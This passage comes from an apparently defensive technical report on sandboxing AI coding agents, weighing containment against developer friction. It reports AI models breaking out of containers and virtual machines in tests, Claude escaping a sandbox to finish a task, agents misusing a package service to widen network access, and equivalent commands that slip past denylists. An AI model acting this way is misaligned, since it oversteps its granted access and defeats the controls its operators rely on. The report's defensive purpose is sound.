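Adding a domain is a one-line edit for the 50-engineer team, and reviewers usually ask whether the site is reputable. Anthropic's API would easily have passed that test for an Anthropic product, so a reviewer also needs to know whether the site accepts uploads, whether it would accept someone else's credentials, and whether it can fetch material from other addresses on request. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, agents used a service meant for downloading packages to get much wider network access. A ready-made list of dozens of domains saves a developer time, but it also grants access to all the functions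 behind them, most of which the team will never use.

Instead of refusing such a domain, a system can restrict what the agent can do there. The proxy that Anthropic added after the leak does this by accepting only the session's own token. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Similarly, in the strongest design that Ubl and Arora describe, when the proxy adds a credential to a header, it overwrites any that the generated code put there.

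These restrictions need custom software. Anthropic found that the hypervisor, which runs the virtual machines, and gVisor, which strengthens its containers, had been dependable, but the allowlist proxy it had written itself had failed. A team that writes its own filter for each destination therefore gets a tighter boundary but also more code that an attacker can examine for mistakes. It makes sense to write filters for the few domains that accept data and that the agent needs, and to leave domains that accept data but aren't needed off the list.

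An allowlist may also cover fewer routes than an administrator assumes. According to Anthropic, Cowork's network rules for business customers do not apply to web search or to tools connected through MCP. For the 50-engineer team, a short list of approved domains would not restrict a database tool that can also send email, so the team would have to limit that tool separately.

### The limits of standard sandboxes

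All of these designs assume that the sandbox holds. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in tests, capable models have broken out of containers that had configuration mistakes or other known weaknesses. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who says that capable models have also broken out of off-the-shelf virtual machines in tests.

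AISI's results are consistent with Anthropic's good experience with its hypervisor and gVisor. Anthropic was describing products in ordinary use, while AISI built weaknesses into its containers and told the models to get out. But a team cannot assume that its agent will never try to escape, since Claude has escaped a sandbox just to finish a task. AISI's results matter most for agents with strong hacking skills and for sandboxes set up in a hurry.

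Some critics conclude that containment will fail as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that recent failures came from incomplete boundaries, such as a shared service with an unchecked route out, and that developers can examine and repair a boundary in ways they cannot repair a model's judgement. The reply is persuasive about those failures, but less so about boundaries that rely on large, general-purpose systems such as a complete virtual machine. The paper acknowledges that dependable boundaries of this kind are difficult to build and check.

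Developers can plan for a breakout. AISI runs each test container inside a hardened virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. Developers can do the same, though they then have a second environment to maintain. They can also run the sandbox on a machine that holds no credentials and has no route to the company's other systems, so an escaped agent can reach much less.

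## What isolation costs developers and how they respond

A boundary costs a team time in four ways. Somebody has to build it, some changes have to get through it, every run has to start inside it, and some work never happens because of it. For the 50-engineer team, the overhead for one year is:

overhead = B + (n × c) + (k × r) + W

- **B** is the cost of building the boundary and keeping it working. The team spreads the initial work over the years it expects to use the boundary.
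- **n** is the number of changes that need something the boundary blocks, such as a new network destination, and **c** is the average cost of getting one through, including the approver's time and the delay.
- **k** is the number of agent runs, and **r** is the extra cost of each run in waiting, computing and interruptions.
- **W** is the value of the work that the team gives up because of the boundary.

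All four terms need the same unit, either hours or money. A change that a developer abandons counts in W, not in n × c. r can be negative, because a boundary that makes permission prompts unnecessary may save more time per run than it adds.

Small startup delays add up when engineers run agents often. Suppose a container adds four hours of work to each of 60 changes a year, or 240 hours in all. If 50 engineers each start ten runs a day for 220 working days, the team has 110,000 runs a year, and each extra second per run adds about 31 hours. An eight-second delay would take about as much time as the extra work on all 60 changes, assuming the engineers wait while the agent starts.

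### Building the boundary and getting changes through it

Vendors build most of the containment for popular agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six coding harnesses, five of which come with a filter that allows some shell commands, refuses others and asks the user about the rest. OpenCode's filter has 10 rules in about 800 lines of code. VS Code's Copilot has a filter with 122 rules in 5,600 lines, which someone has to keep up to date.

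The main burden on a team that adopts a ready-made boundary is configuring it. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, asked 33 current and former users of sandboxes for coding agents what problems they had. Eight named networking, eight had to set up their tools, logins and settings again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox.

Agents also raise n, because they make some of the changes themselves. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents wrote and ran code. In 30.8% of them, the agent later used packages that its first step had not needed, since it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. A team that installs only the packages needed for the first step will therefore have to add more in almost a third of sessions.

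An addition like this is easy if the sandbox can download the package, but some settings are fixed once the sandbox starts. Prasakis tested five sandboxes that run a small virtual machine on a Mac. In three of them, developers must list in advance the ports, or numbered network channels, that the host machine can use to reach programs inside. A developer who later wants to view a website the agent built must restart the sandbox with a new setting. Prasakis wrote one of the five sandboxes, so his descriptions of them are more useful than his scores.

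Zhong and colleagues measured the overhead of small operations that cross an isolation boundary. They gave several agents 112 tasks, each a single file operation, and had a program approve every request. Codex never asked for approval inside the project folder, but it asked about 0.8 times per task outside it. Its tool calls also rose from 1.4 to 2.1 per task, because it first tried each command in its sandbox and had to run it again when that failed.

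### What each run costs

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024), in *IsolateGPT*, measured what it costs to isolate the apps in an assistant based on GPT-4. Normally all the apps share one model's memory, so a dishonest ride-hailing app can plant an instruction that inflates a rival's fares. IsolateGPT gives each app its own compartment, with a separate instance of the model and separate memory. A trusted hub receives the user's request, chooses the app and passes messages between compartments with the user's permission. The researchers compared this with a version that had the same features but no isolation:

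| Kind of query | Queries | Without isolation | With isolation | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No apps | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps, working separately | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Several apps, sharing data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Both versions answered the queries equally well. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the overhead was under 30% for about three-quarters of the queries, but 62 of the 103 queries involved one app or none, so a different mix would have changed that share. A coding agent that combines several tools would have overhead closer to that in the bottom two rows if each tool had its own compartment.

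Almost all the extra time in those rows was spent on the model's planning and on retrieving memory, because each compartment has to work out its part of the task from scratch. Running the apps took a few milliseconds. A sandbox that confines only the agent's commands avoids this delay because it doesn't divide up the agent's reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also calculated the cost of a tenth of the queries and found that IsolateGPT cost "1.85× more". Model prices have fallen a great deal since then, which lowers the absolute cost but not necessarily the ratio. A finished product would probably be faster than this prototype, which restarted every compartment for each query. But the researchers granted all permissions automatically, so their timings exclude any wait for a person to approve requests.

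Start-up is often the longest delay that a sandbox for confining commands adds to each run, and its length depends heavily on how much the team has prepared. Sivaraman and colleagues started a container on a machine that did not yet have its image, the set of files it runs from. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer containing three software packages. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a running environment's memory, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, although each snapshot held only one of the three packages. Over 110,000 runs a year, start-up would take about 530 hours at 17.4 seconds per run and about 12 hours at 0.4 seconds.

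*CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reports a similar gain for environments in which agents practise using a computer. A fresh container took 12.3 seconds to launch and used 6.6 GiB of storage, while an optimised one took 1.7 seconds and used 12.5 MiB. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) cut preparation time from 88.9 seconds to 23.6, but did so by replacing the container with lighter isolation. Preparing an environment in advance saves time without weakening isolation, so it makes sense to try that first.

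A virtual machine can also start quickly. Rivet's *Benchmarks* reports a median start time of 0.44 seconds for E2B, a service that runs agents' code in small virtual machines, although one start in a hundred took 3.15 seconds or more. Rivet sells a competing product, so it has no incentive to overstate E2B's speed. The test ran only a trivial command, so a team that needs large packages would wait longer.

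Start-up time can matter even for long tasks. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 144 coding tasks in containers, typically for 5 to 11 minutes each. Starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, even though the images were already on the machine. Most of the delay came from how one container tool adjusts file ownership in large images (3.5 GB on average), so a different setup might avoid much of it.

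Memory limits how many agents can share a machine. In the same measurements, each agent used about 185 MB at rest and up to 2–4 GB for a second or two while it ran tests or installed packages. If a company reserves the peak amount for every agent, a machine with 128 GB can hold only 32 to 64 of them, and most of the reserved memory is usually idle. These tasks would need the same peak memory without a container, so the overhead is only the unused part of the reservation.

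Lighter work needs far less memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB per idle container and 200 MB at peak, and 512 containers took 5% of a large server's memory. According to LogRocket's *Comparing AI agent sandbox platforms*, several sandboxes have no platform fee if a team hosts them itself, although the team still pays for machines and for people to run them.

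These figures come from different tasks and machines, so they show a range but don't support a ranking. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and access controls on a shared benchmark. The 50-engineer team would learn more by timing its own agent with and without the sandbox for a week.

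### Work that does not happen

Isolation makes some tasks fail. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI completed 75% of the 112 routine tasks, while Claude Code completed 98%. The two use different models, which may explain part of the gap, but Gemini CLI completed 92% of the tasks inside the project folder and only 55% of those outside it. Most of its failures occurred because its policy blocked paths outside the folder. The public complaints that the researchers collected also describe sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors.

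Ubl and Arora, whose company sells cloud sandboxes, blame such compatibility problems for the low use of sandboxes on developers' own computers, but they give no figures. They say that in cloud sandboxes, a virtual machine tailored to the software can even improve compatibility.

In an independent survey by Prasakis of 68 people who use coding agents, 26 ran them in a sandbox, 7 had given up doing so and 35 had never tried. Of the 35 who had never tried, 21 had never considered a sandbox and 9 thought the security benefit was not worth the effort. Nine of the 26 current sandbox users reported no significant difficulty.

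Compatibility problems may explain why some people gave up on sandboxes, but most of those who never tried one had not got far enough to encounter them. Better defaults would probably get these people using sandboxes sooner than better compatibility would. The survey was small and informal, and because a third of the respondents worked in security, sandboxes may be even less common among developers in general.

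### What security monitoring can no longer see

Claude Cowork's virtual machine hid the agent from the security software on employees' laptops. When security teams asked why, Anthropic explained that the virtual machine looked from outside like a single opaque program.

Anthropic's first remedy was to let administrators export logs of the agent's activity, which it acknowledged is not the same as live monitoring. A live alert may let someone stop an agent partway through sending out customer records, whereas a log shows what the agent has already sent.

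Because of this blind spot, a company that must be able to monitor every computer may have to delay or refuse the product, which increases W. If the company instead pays for monitoring that works inside the virtual machine, which Anthropic now offers in a trial, B increases. Isolation also reduces expected loss by limiting what a failure can reach, but it may increase that loss by lengthening the time before anyone notices the failure.

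Other sandboxes have a similar gap. Of the five that Prasakis compared, only Docker's had a built-in way to see which internet domains it had looked up. Without such a record, a team would struggle to investigate a suspected leak or work out which allowlist entries it could remove.

### Approval fatigue and the 84% figure

Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it allowed reads but asked the user before each write, shell command or network connection. Within weeks, users grew tired of the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts.

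That percentage does not prove inattention, because most commands in a coding session are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve most of them. A better measure would be how often users approve requests they should have refused. A company could test this by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of an attack.

Anthropic's usage data show that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This suggests that people stop checking each step as they gain experience and instead intervene when the agent goes off course. Intervening can work when an agent slowly drifts from its task, but it won't stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second. Anthropic expects this kind of supervision to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents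 at once.

IsolateGPT shows how much security can depend on these decisions. In tests by Wu and colleagues, 20.2% of 1,598 attacks succeeded against the version without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% of the attacks produced a permission request, always with a warning, and could succeed only if the user agreed. The tests did not measure whether users would refuse these requests, and users who approve many requests a day may well approve these too.

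Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* presents Claude Code's process sandbox as a way to reduce permission prompts, because commands that stay inside it need no approval. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

The figure shows that most of the prompts had concerned actions the agent could perform inside the boundary, but not how much faster the developers worked. If each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, 100 prompts take almost 17 minutes and the remaining 16 take less than three. But a developer who returns from a meeting to find the agent waiting for an answer loses much more than ten seconds, and one whose tests fail in the sandbox may lose all the time saved. The 84% figure doesn't account for either case, and it comes from Anthropic's own use. Other developers may need to reach outside the sandbox more often.

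The number of permission prompts doesn't measure safety either. An agent can still do harm inside the sandbox, where the prompts have been removed. It might once have had to ask before deleting a day's unsaved work in the project folder, and now it does not. The count also doesn't support Anthropic's claim that the sandbox fully isolates even a successful prompt injection. To test that claim, the company would have to run the same attacks with and without the sandbox and compare the damage.

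### How friction defeats a control

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 harnesses and came mostly from GitHub, but also from forums, social media, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Of these, 158 described incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks demonstrated by researchers or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. Zhong's team labelled the causes of 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then checked its work.

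Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of the reports. Many had turned on "YOLO mode", in which the agent never asks for approval, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 41 reports, the sandbox blocked legitimate tasks, left valuable files exposed, or both. When a command is blocked, some harnesses offer to run it again without the sandbox, and repeated offers encouraged users to turn the sandbox off altogether.

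These counts cover only published complaints, and people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to harm. The reports do show that some users switched off a control because it got in their way.

Friction can also weaken a control that everybody leaves on. A denylist is a list of commands that an agent may never run. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) collected 1,709 denylists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. Its system, ShellSieve, used a language model to suggest commands with the same effect as a forbidden one, then ran each in a sandbox to check. The tests covered seven kinds of file operation, such as reading and deleting. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the denylists that tried to block it missed at least one command that could perform it.

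Chen and Lin think this happens partly because the people who write the lists don't know the less common commands, and partly because they deliberately leave useful commands available. To support the second explanation, they report that commands with several uses got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands with a single use. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a command that can do more things has more chances to get past a list, whatever the list's writer intended. Asking the people who wrote the lists would settle the question.

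To block reading fully, an author would have to add an average of 217 commands to their list, many of which developers need for other purposes. The author must therefore choose between leaving gaps and constantly interrupting ordinary work.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the underlying problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of psychological acceptability holds that a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. They added that people make fewer mistakes when the mechanism matches their idea of what they want to protect.

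The misuse reports illustrate the demand for ease of use. People will not routinely answer hundreds of prompts with care, so they turn the prompts off. The denylists illustrate the mismatch, because developers wanted to protect certain files but had to list commands, and they could not think of every command that might touch a file. A rule about the file itself, enforced by the operating system, would match their intent and apply whichever command the agent used.

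### When a stricter control gives less security

A control protects only the people who keep it on. The share of harm it prevents across a team is the share of people who use it multiplied by the share of harm it prevents for each of them. Suppose a strict sandbox would prevent 95% of the harm to each user, but it breaks so many builds that only 20 of the 50 engineers keep it on. It would prevent 38% of the harm across the team. A milder sandbox that prevents 70% for each user, and that 45 engineers keep on, would prevent 63%. The strict sandbox would prevent more harm only if at least 34 engineers kept it on.

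This calculation assumes that each engineer's agent can harm only that engineer's work. If all the agents can reach the same production database, an attacker may need only one unprotected laptop, so sandboxes for 45 of the 50 engineers may not be enough. The team should then protect the database itself, for example with a read-only account, instead of relying on everyone's sandbox.

An administrator could also prevent developers from turning isolation off, which makes sense for access to production systems or customer data. The friction then moves from skipped protection into n × c and W, as developers wait for exceptions or give up on tasks. Some may run the agent on another computer where the rule does not apply and the security team could not see it. An enforced boundary therefore needs a quick way to approve legitimate exceptions.

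Stricter limits can reduce friction, because a boundary that makes prompts unnecessary can make r negative. Suppose each of the team's runs produces five prompts that take ten seconds each. If a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts and adds two seconds at start-up, every run becomes 40 seconds shorter. The team then saves about 1,200 hours a year, far more than the 340 hours it spends building the boundary and getting changes through it. The engineers would also have fewer requests to judge, which might help them notice the dangerous ones.

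Zhong and colleagues tested both effects with YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. On the 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its completion rate was 99% rather than 98%. They also gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage to the project. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the remaining 3.

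The test projects had no more than 41 lines of code, so damage was easier to spot than it would be in a large project. A user who accepts every change without looking would lose the benefit in those last three cases. Holding changes back also cannot protect secrets, because once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that. YoloFS therefore still prompts the user before an agent opens files in their home directory, where the interruption is most worthwhile.

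## Designs that fix the boundary and leave the rest easy to change

Isolation hinders development most when ordinary changes often cross the boundary. A team can avoid many of these crossings by dividing the system in two. One small, stable part enforces the limits, and the team reviews every change to it carefully. Developers can change everything else whenever they like, including prompts, models and most of the harness, because nothing they do there can widen the limits. By the earlier estimate, isolation makes a system harder to change once more than one change in nine crosses the boundary, so a good design makes crossings rare.

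The harness is a natural place for checks because every tool call passes through it, but developers change it often, and each change can introduce a flaw. Rashidi describes Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model, but contestants still demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. A single bug in how Codex handled input was enough to defeat it. It therefore makes sense to keep the code that enforces the checks apart from the rest of the harness and to review it separately.

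Somebody also has to write the rules correctly. Every enforcement mechanism that Rashidi reviewed assumes that whoever writes the rules is honest, and none deals with that person's mistakes. Reviewers are more likely to catch a mistake in a short set of rules that rarely changes.

### Claude Cowork moves the agent out of the virtual machine

Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop and, separately, its local tool servers out of the virtual machine, but left code execution inside.

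Anthropic moved the loop so that Claude could still respond when the virtual machine failed to start. The virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach, which is why Anthropic claims the move had minimal impact on security. Anthropic gives no measurements, but this argument is convincing for generated code, the part that developers can trust least.

The argument is weaker for the file tools, which now depend on the application's permission checks instead of the virtual machine. Such checks are easy to get wrong. Anthropic warns about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. If the application approves a path before it follows the link, a link inside an approved folder can lead to any file on the device.

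The tool servers moved out of the virtual machine for maintenance reasons. They had the dependency and database problems described earlier and were hard to audit there. Anthropic does not claim that this move had minimal security impact. A malicious server can now do whatever the user's account permits, so protection depends on the administrator's decision to allow a server instead of on the virtual machine's boundary.

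After both moves, Anthropic can update the virtual machine without breaking anybody's tools, and a tool that works with local programs is easy to add. Moving the loop looks like a good tradeoff, since the least trusted code is still confined. The safety of moving the tool servers depends on which ones administrators approve, and approving one takes more care than before because nothing confines a bad server.

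### Reviewed package stores and live package proxies

An agent with no direct route to the internet still needs packages, which it can get from a live package proxy or a reviewed package store. The proxy is a server on the company's network that fetches any package from the public registry when an agent asks for it. The store holds only the versions that somebody has approved.

With a live proxy, any public package takes seconds to install, even one published an hour ago. The team also gets a record of what its agents installed. But a basic proxy passes on malicious packages along with good ones. It also needs its own connection to the outside, which agents may be able to misuse. OpenAI gave its sandboxes access to Artifactory, an internally hosted package service, so that models could install software. Agents later used such a service to reach much more of the network.

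A reviewed store needs no outside connection while agents are running, because a reviewer can copy packages in from another machine. Approved versions install as quickly as before. If an agent invents a package name, the installation fails, whereas a live proxy would fetch any package an attacker had published under that name.

New packages and versions take longer to add because each needs a review first. *Readie* found that agents often need more packages partway through a session, and any package missing from the store interrupts the work. Security fixes also wait for review, so a store with too few reviewers can leave agents using versions with known vulnerabilities.

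Reviewers will also miss some malicious code. Anthropic adds that pinning versions, verifying signatures and reading source code protect against harmful code but not against text that steers the agent, which could appear in a package's documentation.

One compromise is to serve approved packages immediately and hold every new release for a week or two. The delay helps only if someone discovers a malicious release in that time. The attackers in the npm campaign described earlier had been publishing packages since August 2023, so a short delay would not stop every malicious package.

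None of Rashidi's 17 categories of research covers package stores, so the choice between a live proxy and a reviewed store rests more on reasoning than on measurement. A live proxy seems adequate for disposable work when the sandbox holds no secrets. A reviewed store is worth its delays when the agent can reach customer data or production systems.

### Snapshots and rollback

A team can let the agent change anything in its sandbox and undo the mistakes, instead of predicting which commands will do damage. The fixed part is the software that saves and restores the sandbox. Edits, trial installations and configuration changes stay easy to make.

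However, saving an entire sandbox is slow. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured E2B on coding tasks in which the agent tried one approach, backed up and tried another, and found that it took about 1.07 seconds to save a state and 0.42 seconds to restore one. On average, only 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data had changed between steps.

DeltaBox therefore saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current layer of edits and puts an empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching to an earlier set of layers. For the running program, it keeps a paused copy and clones it when needed. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds but causes no delay, because it happens while the agent is waiting for the model to reply. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds. A typical search in these tests involved about 26 saves and 28 restores, which would take roughly 40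 seconds with E2B but delay the agent by only about a twentieth of a second with DeltaBox. An agent that seldom backtracks would gain much less.

DeltaBox is more an undo mechanism than a boundary. Different attempts at a task run in one virtual machine, where they share a kernel and a network proxy. DeltaBox does not save the state of files outside the project folder it manages, and it cannot reverse database writes or other changes to remote systems.

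Somebody must also decide when to undo an agent's changes, and *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) automates that decision. The sandbox runs read-only commands directly and blocks a list of destructive ones. Before running any other command, it copies the project, and it restores the copy if the command fails. It restored the project correctly in all 20 tests.

The sandbox detects failure from the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate whether it worked. A command that deletes the wrong folder without an error returns a success code, so the sandbox would keep the deletion. The perfect score therefore covers only crashes, which are usually the less serious problem. Yan's list of blocked commands probably has gaps too, like most of the denylists that Chen and Lin tested. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the paper's timings, 4.69 seconds without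 the sandbox and 6.51 with it, imply about 39%. Copying the 250 MB project took most of the extra time, and a system like DeltaBox avoids this copying.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole task before any of it takes effect. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon keeps file changes in a shadow copy and outgoing messages in a queue. It also records which results came from which sources, so it can trace the message back to the log before releasing anything.

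The researchers ran 45 risky workflows, all of which broke the rules when run without protection. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while the researchers' versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers chose the workflows and built those versions themselves, so Cordon's lead over well-configured products may be smaller.

Cordon slows outgoing actions because they wait for validation. Adding a tool probably also takes more work, since Cordon has to identify which of the tool's actions leave the machine. Once an action has been released, the team can only compensate for it. If an agent rents a cloud server and then fails a later check, to use Yan's example, the system should have the cloud provider shut the server down, but no similar step works for a leaked customer record.

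### Permissions that expire when a subtask ends

Developers often give an agent access for a single step, then leave that access in place for the whole task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and withdraws this leftover access. Such access matters because agents sometimes do things they weren't asked to do. Rashidi cites research in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%.

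PORTICO follows a contract that somebody writes for each task. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, which events end that access and what is always forbidden. In one example, the agent must add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its tests.
2. It requests the second file. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a temporary handle, which works only for that file and the permitted use.
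3. The agent edits the file, and the tests pass.
4. PORTICO cancels the handle. The agent may still have the file's name in its prompt, but it cannot open the file without a new grant.

PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as a person's approval or a test that PORTICO launched, so the agent cannot affect its access by claiming that it has finished or needs more time.

In ten runs, the agent tried to reuse access after the subtask had ended. PORTICO blocked every attempt, while an otherwise identical system without expiry allowed them all. These runs confirm that expiry works, but they don't measure how often agents misuse leftover access in practice. PORTICO also recorded no forbidden actions in its main tests, but the same contracts defined both what it blocked and what counted as forbidden.

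The results on completed work are more informative:

| Access in the main test of legitimate coding tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of allowed tools and files for the whole task | 97% (180 of 185) |
| PORTICO, with temporary access on request | 87% (161 of 185) |
| PORTICO, with no way to request more | 21% |

Temporary access recovers most of the work that a narrow starting set would block, but about one task in ten still fails when it would have succeeded with a fixed list. In another 42 runs on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31, while a version whose permissions never expired completed all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave no way to renew it.

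Prompts and models stay easy to change because no text from the model can create access. Adding a new kind of task becomes harder because it needs a contract, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long one takes to write. PORTICO also enforces contracts as written, even careless ones. It cannot stop harm done while a permission is active, or any action that reaches the system by a route it doesn't control.

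### Separating the agent's persona from its work

Some companies change how an agent talks far more often than what it is allowed to do. *Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a pattern for these companies, based on a pilot system for financial firms. The persona is the agent's instructions, tone and self-presentation, and execution is the work it does on the company's records. Both reach the model as text, so a reviewer cannot easily tell whether an edit changes only the agent's manner or also its actions. A cautious company would therefore have to recheck everything after every edit.

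Xi puts the persona and execution in separate areas with different rules. Staff can edit the persona without approval. In the execution area, the agent never reads the persona. It follows a fixed procedure, obtains approvals and leaves an audit record. A controlled bridge between the areas accepts structured work orders and returns progress summaries, while client records and documents normally stay where they are.

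The agent's tone and everyday instructions are therefore easy to change, while its procedures and role remain under strict control. The company has to run two sets of rules and keep the bridge working. Xi recommends the pattern only if several people share the agent, its actions need an audit trail and its persona changes often. Otherwise, a single area takes less work.

Xi tested five persona edits, including one that told the agent to skip approvals and rewrite the audit log. None led to a recheck of the execution side. In a separate test with coding agents and five models, the steps stayed the same after all 25 edits. Xi calls this result a construction check because the persona's text had no way to reach the steps. When Xi connected the two, a persona instruction to skip a test changed the steps in all 25 runs, so the separation had kept them unchanged in the earlier test.

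The bridge took less than 0.2% of the running time, but this figure leaves out the wait for approvals, which could easily be the longest delay.

The evidence comes from one pilot and a simplified test, with no measured comparison against an ordinary design. An older version of the pilot system already ignored the persona when it ran procedures, though no rule required it, so Xi could not show that the pattern reduced rechecking. Xi also says the paper is not a security analysis. Someone could still trick the agent into submitting a harmful work order of a permitted kind.

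The rule about documents also needed an exception. The pilot's search function returned document text across the bridge, and Xi kept this behavior, with sensitive details masked. A team that adopts the pattern should expect similar pressure for exceptions.

The pattern would suit the 50-engineer team less well. Most of a coding agent's instructions describe how to do the work, so the part that people can edit freely would contain little.

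### Isolation that varies by stage

Teams may also want to vary isolation over a system's life, with loose limits on a prototype and strict ones in production. The needs do differ:

| Stage | What makes isolation costly | A reasonable minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Developers try new tools and packages every day | A disposable sandbox with invented data and no real credentials |
| Evaluation | Some safeguards can hide what the model is able to do | No route to outside systems, and monitoring that the agent cannot alter |
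| Training | Thousands of sandboxes must start quickly | Many light sandboxes inside one strong outer boundary |
| Production | Customers depend on the service | Reviewed packages, narrow permissions and tight egress control |

Speed matters most in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Each round may need dozens of identical sandboxes, and expensive processors sit idle if training has to wait for them. Dong and colleagues estimate that, with 16 or 64 sandboxes per round, the processors would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox and 66–67% with E2B. DeltaBox is faster partly because it runs many attempts in one virtual machine. This leaves the attempts less isolated from each other, which is acceptable if that machine is well contained and holds nothing valuable.

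Loose early limits are reasonable for a prototype that uses a publicly released model and invented data. The usual argument for them, that a system without customers cannot do much harm, fails for companies that develop models. These companies train and test each model before deciding whether to release it, so their most capable model may be one that only their own staff can use. Anthropic, for example, held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too great.

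An internal model may also have fewer safeguards. OpenAI says that a research model not intended for public release drove the Hugging Face incident. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model was being evaluated with some safeguards disabled, and that OpenAI's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the company had stronger monitoring on its released products than on a more dangerous internal model. Its plan of action begins with better security for its research systems.

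The isolation a system needs depends more on what the model can do, which safeguards are off and what it can reach than on its stage of development. A company can keep the outer boundary equally strong at every stage and relax only the rules inside it, such as which packages an agent may install. Developers then keep most of the freedom they want early on, and an unreleased model is never less contained than a released one.

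### Which requests still need a security review

Suppose the 50-engineer team adopts a reviewed package store and permissions that expire. Its engineers and agents make 1,000 requests in a year, in these invented but plausible proportions:

| Request | Times a year | Security review? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a prompt | 135 | No |
| Switch to another publicly released model | 5 | No, but the team retests the agent |
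| Install a package version that is in the store | 300 | No |
| Add a package or version to the store | 40 | Yes |
| Read approved database tables while fixing a bug | 500 | No, the permission opens and closes under an existing rule |
| Add a tool, a database table or a network destination | 15 | Yes |
| Give a tool write access | 5 | Yes |

Only 60 of the 1,000 requests need a review. At four hours each, the reviews take 240 hours a year. Of those, 160 hours go to packages, which the team did not review before because its egress allowlist let every public package through. The store therefore makes the system slower to change, but the team now checks code that used to run without review.

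Expiring permissions add little review work but may cause failed tasks. If the ten-point gap in Santos-Grueiro's main test applied here, about 50 of the 500 database tasks would go unfinished. Sorting them out at half an hour each would take another 25 hours. The real number could be quite different, because Santos-Grueiro did not test databases and designed the test tasks to need extra access partway through. The team could avoid the failures with a permanent read-only permission, but then every session could read customer records, including sessions in which the agent is reading a stranger's bug report.

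The developer who wants both changes by this afternoon gets the package in minutes if it is already in the store. The database tool has to wait for a review, but the next engineer who needs it can use it without asking anyone.

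## How architects weigh ease of change against containment

The 50-engineer team could adopt a reviewed package store, expiring permissions, a virtual machine or some combination. Each would add some protection but slow some changes. One established way to compare such options is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) describe in *ATAM*, a report for the Software Engineering Institute. The method is much older than language-model agents, but it suits this conflict. One of its examples is an online shop whose two main goals are keeping customers' data private and responding quickly to a competitive market.

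### From business goals to scenarios

An evaluation has nine steps:

1. The lead evaluator explains the method to everyone taking part.
2. The project manager presents the business goals, such as high security or a fast release.
3. The architect presents the design.
4. The architect names the main approaches in it, such as a proxy that holds the agent's credentials.
5. The evaluators, architect and manager build a utility tree, which breaks the goals down into scenarios, and rate each scenario.
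6. The evaluators examine how the design handles the top-rated scenarios.
7. A wider group, including users, testers and administrators, proposes more scenarios and votes on them.
8. The evaluators check the design against the scenarios with the most votes.
9. The evaluators report what they found.

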